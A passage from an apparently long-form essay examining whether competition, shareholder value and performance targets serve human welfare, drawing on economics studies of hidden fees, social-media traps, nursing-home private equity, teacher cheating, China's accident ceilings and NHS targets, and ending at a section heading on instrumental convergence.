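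Investors supply part of the missing price, because companies whose future emissions will do more damage pay more to raise money, but the extra cost covers only a small fraction of that damage. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Carbon Burden*, put the cost to society of American companies' future emissions at 131 percent of the companies' total stock-market value.

### Consumer sovereignty

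Many defenses of business rest on a simpler idea than the welfare theorem, that companies serve people because customers can refuse to buy. This is consumer sovereignty, the claim that buyers' choices decide what firms produce. The economist William Hutt popularized the phrase in *Economists and the Public* (1936), where he compared shoppers to citizens who give orders by demanding goods or not demanding them. Hutt did not think shoppers always chose wisely, but he thought their power to choose protected them from having someone else's taste imposed on them. He complained that monopolies weakened this power by keeping goods artificially scarce.

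John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that companies in a rich country create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbors. If a company has to persuade people to want a product before selling it, the sale is weak evidence that they needed it. Galbraith concluded that rich societies make too many consumer goods and spend too little on public services such as schools and parks.

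Hayek replied in 1961 that this does not follow. Apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn almost all their wants from others. Nobody could want to read a particular novel before a novelist had written it, but that does not make literature worthless. He added that many producers, friends and teachers influence what a person wants, so no single producer can decide it.

Hayek is right that a want can come from outside a person and still be worth satisfying. His second point is weaker, because a seller can do well without deciding what people want. The seller may only need to hide part of the price, or make life unpleasant for those who refuse to buy. Economists have since studied both practices, and competition does not reliably solve either problem.

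### Why rivals may not expose a hidden price

Even when hotels overcharge for parking and phone calls, an honest rival may not advertise the fact and take their customers. Gabaix and Laibson explained why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006).

In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a Hilton room costs the company $100 to supply. Guests who do not think ahead spend another $20 on extras that cost the hotel nothing. Competition for guests drives the advertised price down to $80, so Hilton just breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras and warns everyone about Hilton's add-on charges. But a guest who heeds the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a cell phone and taking taxis. Even counting the inconvenience as $10, this guest pays the equivalent of $90, so Hilton is still the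 better deal. Transparent's warning teaches Hilton's customers to save money but does not persuade them to switch. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The result depends on how many guests are unaware. If a share α of them pay the $20, competition sets the room price at 100 − 20α. An aware guest pays that price plus the equivalent of $10 in inconvenience, which together come to less than Transparent's $100 whenever α is more than one half. In general, hidden prices can persist when α > e/p̄, where p̄ is the most a hotel can charge for the extras and e is the dollar value of the inconvenience of avoiding them. If 80 percent of guests are unaware, the room price is $84. Unaware guests pay $104 in total, aware guests pay $84 and bear the inconvenience, and the hotel still only breaks even.

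A regulator who looked only for excessive profits would therefore find nothing wrong, even though unaware guests subsidize aware ones, and aware guests put effort into avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide. Adding more hotels would not help, because hotels already compete hard on the advertised price, which is a proxy for the full cost of the stay. Making enough guests aware would help, because hotels would start to reveal the prices of their extras once fewer than half of guests were unaware.

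Some evidence supports the assumption that many buyers are unaware. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In a British survey, half of respondents knew nothing about their own bank's fees. Customers do learn, and they pay less in these bank fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, and companies invent new fees.

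### Products that people use and wish did not exist

Hotel guests can learn to avoid the extras. Social media may be different, because people can understand it fully and still feel unable to leave.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested what happens when individuals leave Facebook. In 2018 they recruited about 2,700 American users and asked how much they would want to be paid to give up the site for four weeks. The median was about $100. Among those who would accept $102 or less, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the others. Leaving freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. Those who left knew less about the news but reported slightly higher well-being (by 0.09 standard deviations), and they continued to use Facebook less after the payments stopped.

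If people always chose what was best for them, they should not feel better after losing a service they had wanted $100 to give up. But the improvement was small, and people may value Facebook for reasons unrelated to mood. So the experiment gives a reason to doubt that heavy use proves a benefit, but it is much weaker evidence that Facebook harms its users.

Allcott's volunteers left while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what people would choose if everyone around them left too. More than 1,000 American college students stated how much money they would need, or would give up, in three four-week situations. The researchers told them that their answers could determine real payments, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Everyone at a university would leave together only if two-thirds of its students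 took part, and students put the chance of that at about 45 percent for Instagram.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when the others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The numbers make sense if a platform hurts people who are not on it. If missing out on everyone else's conversations is unpleasant enough, a student can gain from joining and still be worse off than if nobody used the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. On the TikTok averages, a student who left alone would be $79 ($55 plus $24) worse off than if nobody on campus used it.

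By this measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. When the researchers asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The follow-up brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that people who did not use the platforms would pay even more to get rid of them. The same questions about map apps did not produce this result, so the answers probably do not reflect a general dislike of technology companies.

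The respondents were students imagining a month without a platform on one campus, and older adults may feel differently. The Instagram result is also fairly weak, with an average of $6 and most users not in the trap. But the pattern undermines the usual inference that people benefit from the products they use, without assuming that anyone is confused or addicted. It also supports a version of Galbraith's objection that Hayek's reply does not answer, which is that a company can profit by making it worse to go without its product. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest Apple's green message bubbles as an example, because the bubbles show iPhone users when a friend has a different phone.

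Banning one platform might not free people from the trap, because some of the pressure to keep up might move to other apps. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and Jiménez-Durán found that people valued other social apps considerably more when they considered a ban on TikTok for everyone than when they considered giving it up alone.

### Hospitals that compete on quality

The National Health Service (NHS) in England offers some of the better evidence that competition can serve people, because the government has tried it under two sets of rules. In the 1990s hospitals could compete on price for contracts from public buyers. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Competition and Quality* (2008), found that hospitals with more competitors cut waiting times but had higher death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could easily see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates, so hospitals had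 reason to save money in ways buyers would not notice.

From 2006 patients could choose their hospital, and the government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper compared how death rates changed after the reform at hospitals with more and less competition nearby. Death rates fell more where competition was stronger, without extra spending. A 10 percent drop in their measure of market concentration was associated with about a 3 percent drop in deaths after heart attacks. Zack Cooper and colleagues found a similar result in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011).

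Critics found this implausible because people having a heart attack go wherever the ambulance takes them. The researchers replied that heart-attack deaths indicate how well a hospital is run in general, and that hospitals which improve to attract other patients also improve their emergency care. That is reasonable, but the link is indirect, and areas with many hospitals differ from areas with few in other ways. The contrast between the two periods is more persuasive than either study alone, because similar hospitals responded to competition in opposite ways when the rules changed.

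### The conditions for competition to work

These cases fit a simple calculation. Suppose a company is considering a change to its product. The change is really worth v dollars to buyers, but they judge it to be worth v̂ when they choose where to shop. It costs the company c to make, it does d of damage to outsiders, and the company pays t in taxes or compensation for that damage. If customers can easily switch between companies, this company can charge v̂ more for the changed product, so it gains when

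v̂ − c − t > 0,

while people as a whole gain, measured in dollars, when

v − c − d > 0.

The company will make the right decision if buyers judge the product correctly (v̂ = v) and the company pays for the damage (t = d), but neither condition has to hold exactly. Suppose a cheaper ingredient saves a food company $2 a jar and does $5 of harm to the health of whoever eats it. If shoppers notice only $1 of the harm, the company gains $1 by using the ingredient, although people lose $3 overall. A label that made shoppers aware of $3 of the harm would be enough to stop the company, because it would then lose $1 on each jar.

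Without competition, the company might use the cheap ingredient even if shoppers knew everything, because they could not switch to another seller. But when shoppers notice only $1 of the harm, competition makes things worse. A company that kept the better ingredient would have to charge $2 more for a jar that seemed only $1 better, and it would lose customers to companies that used the cheap one. More competition therefore helps when a company ignores its customers, but it is a bad remedy when customers cannot see what they are getting or when the harm falls on somebody else.

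Customers also need to be able to refuse a product without suffering for it. A student will pay up to u(1, X) − u(0, X) for TikTok, so the company can raise that amount by improving the app or by making things worse for people who stay off it. Both would appear as a rise in v̂ in the calculation above.

Finally, v is measured in dollars, so a company that passes all these tests will still serve Anna before Ben. The NHS avoided this in 2006 by paying for treatment out of taxes, so a hospital received as much for treating a poor patient as for treating a rich one with the same illness.

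## Shareholder value as a stand-in for what companies are for

The food company with the harmful ingredient was pursuing profit directly. In a large company with outside owners, an executive usually makes that kind of choice, and others judge her by additional measures. Profit is a proxy for human welfare, and the share price is a proxy for future profit. Investors estimate what the shares are worth partly from each quarter's earnings, and a bonus formula may convert those earnings into the executive's pay. Shareholder value is the company's market worth to its owners, treated as the goal managers should maximize, and it sits in the middle of this chain.

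### From human welfare to a bonus

Suppose a chemical company can spend $10 million this year on maintaining a plant. The work would save $25 million in repairs over the next five years and prevent leaks that would cause $8 million of illness in the nearby town, for a net gain to society of $23 million. The company's profit doesn't include the illness unless a court or a tax makes the company pay for it, but the maintenance would still raise profit by $15 million.

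The share price should reflect that $15 million if investors know about it, but they cannot see worn valves. Share prices can also be much too high. The economist Michael Jensen, a leading advocate of shareholder value, warned in 2005 that managers of an overvalued company may seriously damage it while trying to justify the price.

Earnings are a worse measure. Accountants record the cost of maintenance immediately, but the savings arrive later, so this year's earnings fall by $10 million. Suppose the manager receives a $500,000 bonus if earnings reach $100 million and nothing otherwise. If earnings are on track for $104 million, the maintenance costs her the whole bonus. If they are on track for $85 million, she has lost the bonus anyway and has a reason to move extra costs into this year to make next year's target easier to reach.

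Jensen recommended in 2003 that companies instead pay managers bonuses that rise in a straight line with performance. If her bonus were half a percent of earnings, the maintenance would cost this manager $50,000 now and bring her $125,000 later, provided she still worked there. The owners can gain at the town's expense at the first link in the chain, and further down, the numbers can lead a manager to hurt the owners as well.

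### The case for a single goal

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of profit as a goal. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they wish. He thought the owners would generally want it to make as much money as possible within society's basic rules, which for him included ethical custom as well as law. A 1962 version, which Elrick and Thies quote, also ruled out deception and fraud. Friedman objected to executives spending company money on social causes partly because he thought they were taxing owners, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody had elected them to do so.

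Jensen and William Meckling added an argument about waste in 1976. When a founder owns her whole company, a $1,000 luxury for her office costs her $1,000. After she sells 90 percent of the shares, it costs her $100, so she may buy it even if she values it at only $150. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, which gives her a reason to accept supervision. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses, together with the expense of supervision, agency costs. The share price gives scattered owners a cheap but imperfect way to monitor managers. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, describes Jensen's work on agency as the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

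Jensen made his best argument in 2001, in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*. A manager told to raise profits, wages, market share and product quality all at once has no way to choose when these conflict. She can also defend almost anything she does. She can say that closing a factory serves the shareholders or that keeping it open serves the workers, so nobody can show that she failed. Jensen proposed that managers look after their stakeholders (workers, customers, suppliers and others with an interest in the company) but settle conflicts between them by choosing whatever most increases the company's long-run value.

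This is a good argument for having one clear goal to settle conflicts, but it does not show that the goal should be market value. A company that aimed only to employ as many people as possible would have a clear goal too. The case for market value depends on profit serving people, and Jensen accepted that this fails where there are monopolies or externalities, which he wanted governments to deal with.

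### What shareholders want besides money

In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), the law professor Lynn Stout argued that shareholders do not share a single interest. Some hold shares for decades and others for days, and most are also workers and consumers with an interest in clean air. In her view, a company that treats them all as if they cared only about today's share price serves the most short-sighted and least scrupulous among them.

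*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) models a similar point, using the example of a company that can choose between two ways of operating.

| | Profit | Damage to outsiders | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |

Let λ be the weight a shareholder gives to the damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as money). She votes for the clean method if 100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6.

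Friedman would have told the shareholder to take the larger profit and do good with it herself. That works if the damage is cheap to undo. If someone could clean up the pollution for $45, the dirty method would leave $105 after the cleanup, compared with $100 from the clean method. But often nobody can undo the harm that cheaply. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder worried about mass shootings might achieve less by donating her dividends to gun control than Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

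A takeover can defeat such shareholders even when they all agree. Suppose every shareholder has λ = 0.9 and would vote for the clean method, so the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120. He adds that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force out the remaining owners at a price that values it at $105.

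Someone who owns 1 percent can sell her stake for $1.20. If she refuses and the bid succeeds, she gets $1.05. If the bid fails, she would have done better by selling for $1.20 and buying her shares back for $1. Her decision is very unlikely to change the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for it. Everyone reasons the same way and sells. The bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $30, the old shareholders gain $20, and outsiders lose $60.

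The reverse takeover does not happen in this model, because someone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay at least $150 for it and would then own a company earning $100. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". As on Alexander's lake, people make individually sensible choices that lead to a result they would all have voted against.

The model assumes that people feel responsible only for outcomes their choice might decide. It would not apply to a shareholder who refused on principle to sell to a polluter. Hart and Zingales also say that this kind of takeover has largely ended in the United States, because court decisions make it hard to force out holdouts at a much lower price and poison pills effectively require a vote. They think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize market value.

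Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on broad questions of policy. This would probably stop only fairly large harms. A shareholder who weighed a dollar of damage half as heavily as a dollar of profit would accept the dirty method in the example until the damage passed $100. Hart and Zingales admit that shareholders with varied moral views may not produce a coherent policy by voting, which is the problem List and Pettit found in courts and committees. Wealthier people also get more of the votes. The richest tenth of Americans held 84 percent of stock in 2016, according to *Big Business puts the shareholder value myth in the grave* (2019), a Los Angeles Times column, so the welfare of shareholders still differs noticeably from the welfare of the public.

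### What the law requires of directors

Executives sometimes say the law leaves them no choice. After his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, Martin Shkreli cited a duty under the law of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have justified keeping the price down by arguing that raising it would ruin the company's reputation.

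People who believe in a strict duty often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. Michigan's supreme court declared that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop him from expanding his factories, saying that judges are not business experts.

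Courts' reluctance to second-guess directors is the basis of the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors made a decision in good faith, with adequate information and in the company's interest, and a shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs were losing money because the team's president refused to install lights for night games. The president allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case.

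*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) shows how directors can go too far in putting other goals ahead of shareholder value. Craigslist, a classified advertising website that published most advertisements for free, had two controlling shareholders and a minority shareholder, eBay. The controlling shareholders adopted a poison pill to protect the site's community-minded culture after their deaths. A Delaware judge struck it down because directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not use a poison pill to defend a policy that openly rejects increasing the company's value for stockholders. He did not order Craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements.

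Directors of an ordinary Delaware company therefore cannot openly abandon their stockholders' financial interests, and when they sell control of the company they must normally seek the best price they can reasonably get. They have much more freedom in everyday decisions. They can raise wages or withdraw a dangerous product if they can connect the decision to the company's long-term interest, which is usually easy. Lawyers still disagree about what directors must aim for. Stout treated *Dodge* as a poor guide to modern law, while Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, insisted that directors must treat stockholder welfare as the end and other interests as means to it. Neither position requires directors to choose the most profitable option every time.

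### Executives who would give up value to hit a target

If the law leaves so much room, something else must explain why executives watch short-term numbers so closely. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked about 400 financial executives what their companies might do if they were about to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value, and only 8 percent said they would change their accounting assumptions. Asked separately, 78 percent said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

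Bonuses appeared to matter less than careers. More than three-quarters of the executives agreed that managers want to hit targets partly to protect their reputations, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Investors assume that a healthy company can always find a few more cents of earnings per share, so they take a small miss as a sign of serious trouble. One executive compared this to seeing one cockroach and assuming hundreds more are behind the walls. Companies might do better if they all stopped managing their earnings, but one that stopped alone could see its share price fall. An executive who cuts maintenance to hit a target may therefore be making a reasonable choice for her current shareholders.

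Only about a tenth of the executives approached replied, and their answers about an imagined quarter may differ from what they would do in a real one. The survey also took place soon after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, when executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts. On the other hand, people have little reason to invent stories about harming their own company, so the true figures could be higher. The survey is good evidence that many executives considered such sacrifices normal, and it helps explain why, but it is much weaker evidence of how much value companies lose. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by the same researchers, claims that the loss exceeded that from recent high-profile frauds, but answers to hypothetical questions cannot really support a comparison in dollars. Studies of what happened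 after owners strengthened financial incentives, as private equity firms did in nursing homes, provide better evidence of the effects.

### Promises to serve everyone

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, said that companies should deliver value to all their stakeholders. The statement, signed by 181 executives, replaced a 1997 policy that put shareholders first. Zingales called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite" (Fortune, 2021).

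*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) used more than 600 corporate documents to check what 128 of the companies did over the next two years. Most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first, including most of those that had updated their guidelines since signing. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing had not required any change. The companies also continued to tie directors' pay to the share price, and none tied it to how stakeholders fared.

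These documents are quite convincing evidence that the companies had not bound themselves to anything new, but less direct evidence of how they treated people. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also scored better on their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, but they already did when they signed, so the statement may have attracted more responsible companies without changing them. Even if some signatories meant what they said, a worker or a town would have had no way to hold them to it, much as Jensen's argument predicts.

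A public benefit corporation names a public benefit in its charter. Under a Delaware law of 2013, its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Directors therefore avoid the difficulty Craigslist had, because they no longer need to pretend that every generous decision will be profitable. But only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, and the people the company harms cannot. Hart and Zingales doubted that such suits would often succeed, because courts already protect directors from most complaints about profit, and a mission is much harder to measure.

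Anthropic is one of two leading AI companies that have tried to add outside control. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they do not gain from a higher share price. However, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

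OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the board of a public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general that on questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors would consider only its mission and not stockholders' returns. This commitment is stricter than Delaware law, which requires directors to balance the two, and it gives the attorney general some grounds to intervene. The reorganization also ended the limits on investors' profits that OpenAI had introduced in 2019.

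An earlier episode suggests that such control may be weak under pressure. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

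## Natural experiments on stronger targets in firms and public agencies

The executives who talked of cutting maintenance were answering a survey, but some owners and governments have actually raised the stakes for meeting a numerical target. Researchers could then compare the results with what happened elsewhere. Economic theory gives a fairly precise idea of what to look for in these cases.

### Two tasks and one measure

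In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker who divides her effort between a task her employer can measure and one it cannot. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills, but the school also wants pupils to be curious and to write and reason well.

Suppose a teacher who likes her job spends 20 hours a week on basic skills and 20 on everything else. After the school offers a bonus for test scores, she spends 30 hours on basic skills and 12 on the rest. Each hour she spends on basic skills is worth $30 to her pupils.

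| Weekly value to pupils | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| If an hour of other teaching is worth $30 | $1,200 | $1,260 |
| If an hour of other teaching is worth $40 | $1,400 | $1,380 |

Test scores rise whether or not the bonus helps, so the school cannot judge the bonus from the scores. The teacher gave up 0.8 hours of other teaching for each hour she added to basic skills, so the bonus can help only if an hour of basic skills is worth more than 0.8 hours of the other teaching.

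Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a general formula for the best bonus, α, per unit of measured performance:

α = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the effort lost from the unmeasured task for each unit gained on the measured one. The denominator makes the bonus smaller the more the worker dislikes risk (r), the more luck affects the measure (σ²) and the faster extra work becomes a burden (k). With the numbers above, B₁ − sB₂ is 30 − 24 = 6 in the first case and 30 − 32 = −2 in the second, where a fixed salary is better than any bonus. If the two tasks help each other, s is negative, and a bonus for the measured task improves both.

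When a worker can shift her time freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, even a small bonus for the measured task draws all her time to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best in this case if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. This may explain why so many employers pay flat salaries even when they could measure part of the job. The proof applies only to people who would do some good work without a bonus. Another remedy is to split the job, so that, for example, one teacher could earn bonuses for teaching basic skills while a colleague on a fixed salary taught writing.

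### Private equity in nursing homes

A private equity firm typically buys a company with borrowed money and sells it within three to seven years. The fund's managers usually keep 20 percent of the profit, so they have a stronger reason than most owners to raise a company's value quickly. In American nursing homes, the government pays most of the bill at a daily rate that does not depend on the quality of care, which patients find hard to judge. Good care therefore often goes unrewarded, like the teacher's unmeasured task.

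Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. They compared each purchased home before and after the sale, then subtracted the change over the same years at homes that private equity did not buy. This removes the effect of lasting differences between homes, such as size or location. Buyers might still have picked homes that were about to get worse, but death rates at those homes were not rising faster than elsewhere before the purchase.

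After a purchase, homes also admitted fewer people with conditions such as dementia, so a home's death rate could stay flat while its care got worse. The simple comparison found that the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home near where they live. For each patient, they compared the distance to the nearest private equity home with the distance to the nearest other home. In the half of patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home, 24 percent went to one, compared with 4 percent in the other half. The two halves were very similar in age, sex and health. If the death rate were 0.4 percentage points higher in the first half, for example, the 20-point difference in where patients went would imply that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2 percentage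 points.

The full calculation gave an increase of about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent, in the chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days. That implies roughly 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3 percent fewer hours per patient after a purchase. Registered nurses, who are more highly trained, worked 10 percent more. Gupta and colleagues suggest that regulators' close attention to registered nurses may explain the difference, which is what the two-task model would predict. But they calculated from earlier research that the staffing cuts would raise mortality by only about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the total increase.

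The homes also extended the stays of patients who would otherwise have left early, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays in full for only the first 20 days. Interest payments more than tripled. Because a purchase changed a home's debts and management as well as its owner's incentives, the study cannot show how much of the harm came from the stronger profit motive alone.

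The 11 percent figure applies most directly to patients who went to a private equity home because it was close. Deaths rose proportionally more among healthier patients than sicker ones, perhaps because healthier patients depended more on the daily care that homes had cut. Patients who would have been the most reluctant to choose such a home were unaffected or did slightly better there. The researchers conclude that the harm fell on "a subset of patients". Under stronger assumptions, they also estimate that the average patient in their data would face a 2.3-point increase, so the subset is probably not small.

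The main result changed little between versions. The first, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), reported a 10 percent rise in mortality and 20,150 deaths. A 2023 revision left out nonprofit homes, which may have aims besides profit, and raised the estimate to 11 percent. The version published in 2024 kept that figure. Other results changed more. The estimated effect on an average patient was 1.3 points in the first version, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimated increase in total bills from admission until 90 days after discharge fell from 11 percent to 6 percent. The first version also reported a 50 percent rise in the use of antipsychotic drugs, which the revision does not include among its measures of well-being.

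Other research on private equity in nursing homes is mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of worse care, though it did not look at deaths. Another study they cite found that private equity owners increased nursing staff at homes facing strong competition and reduced it elsewhere.

### Cheating in Chicago schools

A worker can also raise a number without doing more of either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes answers to a state test to improve her performance rating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt tried to find out how common such cheating was in Chicago, where low scores could put a school on probation.

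Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for strange answer sheets, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened.

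Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that a retest of more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002 supported the method. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged for likely cheating. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains, so their pupils had become better at the test. But the retest could not show whether their teachers had neglected writing or reasoning to achieve this.

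### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

China introduced "death ceilings" in 2004 after years of increasingly severe accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces, according to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). The national aim was to cut accidental deaths by 2.5 percent a year, according to the blog Econlife (2015). Each province received ceilings for different kinds of accident, and exceeding them hurt its officials' chances of promotion.

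Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp break at the ceiling in the number of deaths that provinces reported. If the ceiling is 100, chance alone should make 101 deaths nearly as common as 99. Officials can make mines safer, but they can hardly control accidents that precisely, so the break suggests that some of them manipulated the figures.

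Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials a career incentive to improve safety. Fisman and Wang take this as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. They may well be right, because city officials are closer to the mines and building sites. But the policy also gave more people a reason to hide deaths, so the drop probably overstates the number of lives saved.

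Fisman and Wang found no evidence that officials also gamed the system by reporting extra deaths. A province's deaths in one year affected its ceiling for the next, so a province well below its ceiling could have done this to get an easier target.

### Ambulances and waiting lists in England

In the early 2000s the English government set targets for the NHS, published ratings of how well each organization met them, and threatened the managers of those that failed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this a combination of targets and terror, compared it with Soviet planning, and argued that it wrongly treated the part of health care that officials could measure as the whole.

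Ambulance services had to respond within eight minutes to 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed widely in which calls they counted as life-threatening. No target covered patients with less urgent needs, and Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that some of them waited several hours.

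Some of the improvement was probably real. Wales, which had the same eight-minute target but no published ratings, missed it by a wide margin. But false records make it hard to say how much faster English ambulances became. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood point out that when reported figures meet a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well.

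The evidence on hospital waiting times is more favorable to targets. In England, the government cut the maximum acceptable wait for planned treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008 (Office of Health Economics, *You Don't Always Get What You Want*). Scotland had much the same health system but did not adopt the English regime. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the shares of waiting-list patients who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months fell in England relative to Scotland. Both published and unpublished data showed this relative fall, though its size differed between them.

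Wales is a second comparison for England, with similar funding and goals. By 2002 waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to a London School of Economics account of Bevan's research. According to the same account, his colleagues had found signs of gaming by English hospitals, so real progress and false reporting happened together.

Hospitals could still have shortened waits by letting other care get worse, as English hospitals seem to have done when they competed on price in the 1990s. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), by the same team as the Scottish comparison, found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or that patients left in worse health. The paper suggests that targets may work where people broadly agree on what needs to improve. Rapid growth in NHS budgets may also have helped, by letting hospitals treat more people without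 taking as much from other patients.

### When a target improves the service

The English waiting lists are a fairly clear exception to Goodhart's law, if the law is read as saying that a target always ruins its own measure. Patients want to avoid long waits, so the measure was close to the goal. They also know how long they have waited, which makes large falsehoods harder to keep up. Miners who had died could not correct the provincial records, and officials whose careers depended on those records had a reason to alter them. A retest by outsiders, as in Chicago, is one way to check whether a gain is real, at least on the skills the test covers.

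Cutoffs increase the temptation to cheat. An ambulance service could improve its score on the eight-minute target by changing a record from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50, but not by cutting a response from 20 minutes to 12. Jacob and Levitt also warn about sharp thresholds. A penalty that rose gradually, like Jensen's straight-line bonuses, would weaken the temptation, though people might still neglect unmeasured work. The reviewers who later redesigned the ambulance targets improved the measure itself by counting the time until the right vehicle arrived.

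These studies do not show whether public agencies respond to targets better or worse than firms do, because none compares the two doing the same work. The nursing home study compares for-profit homes only with each other. Managers in both settings seem to protect what others check and cut back on the rest. Profit is usually harder to fake than a response time, because auditors can trace the money, but it leaves out more of what patients care about. A government can replace a bad target when it notices the damage, but a nursing home's owners have little reason to give up profit as their goal.

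But a government that pays for most nursing home care can change what is profitable. Atul Gupta told Knowledge at Wharton that Medicare could tie payments to performance, and called the lack of mortality data in its quality ratings "a glaring omission". Paying homes for keeping patients alive would also reward them for turning away the sickest people, and private equity homes already admit healthier patients. Medicare could adjust the payments for how sick patients are on arrival, but it would have to rely partly on assessments that the homes fill in themselves.

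## Lobbying, growth and regulatory capture as tests of power-seeking

A nursing-home chain that scores badly on Medicare's quality ratings can improve its care, improve its paperwork, or ask Congress to change the ratings. Stross expected companies of every kind to try to change the rules whenever that was the easiest way to raise revenue. He took the idea from a thesis about machines, but it can be tested on existing organizations using the political record of companies and agencies.

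### Instrumental convergence and its predictions

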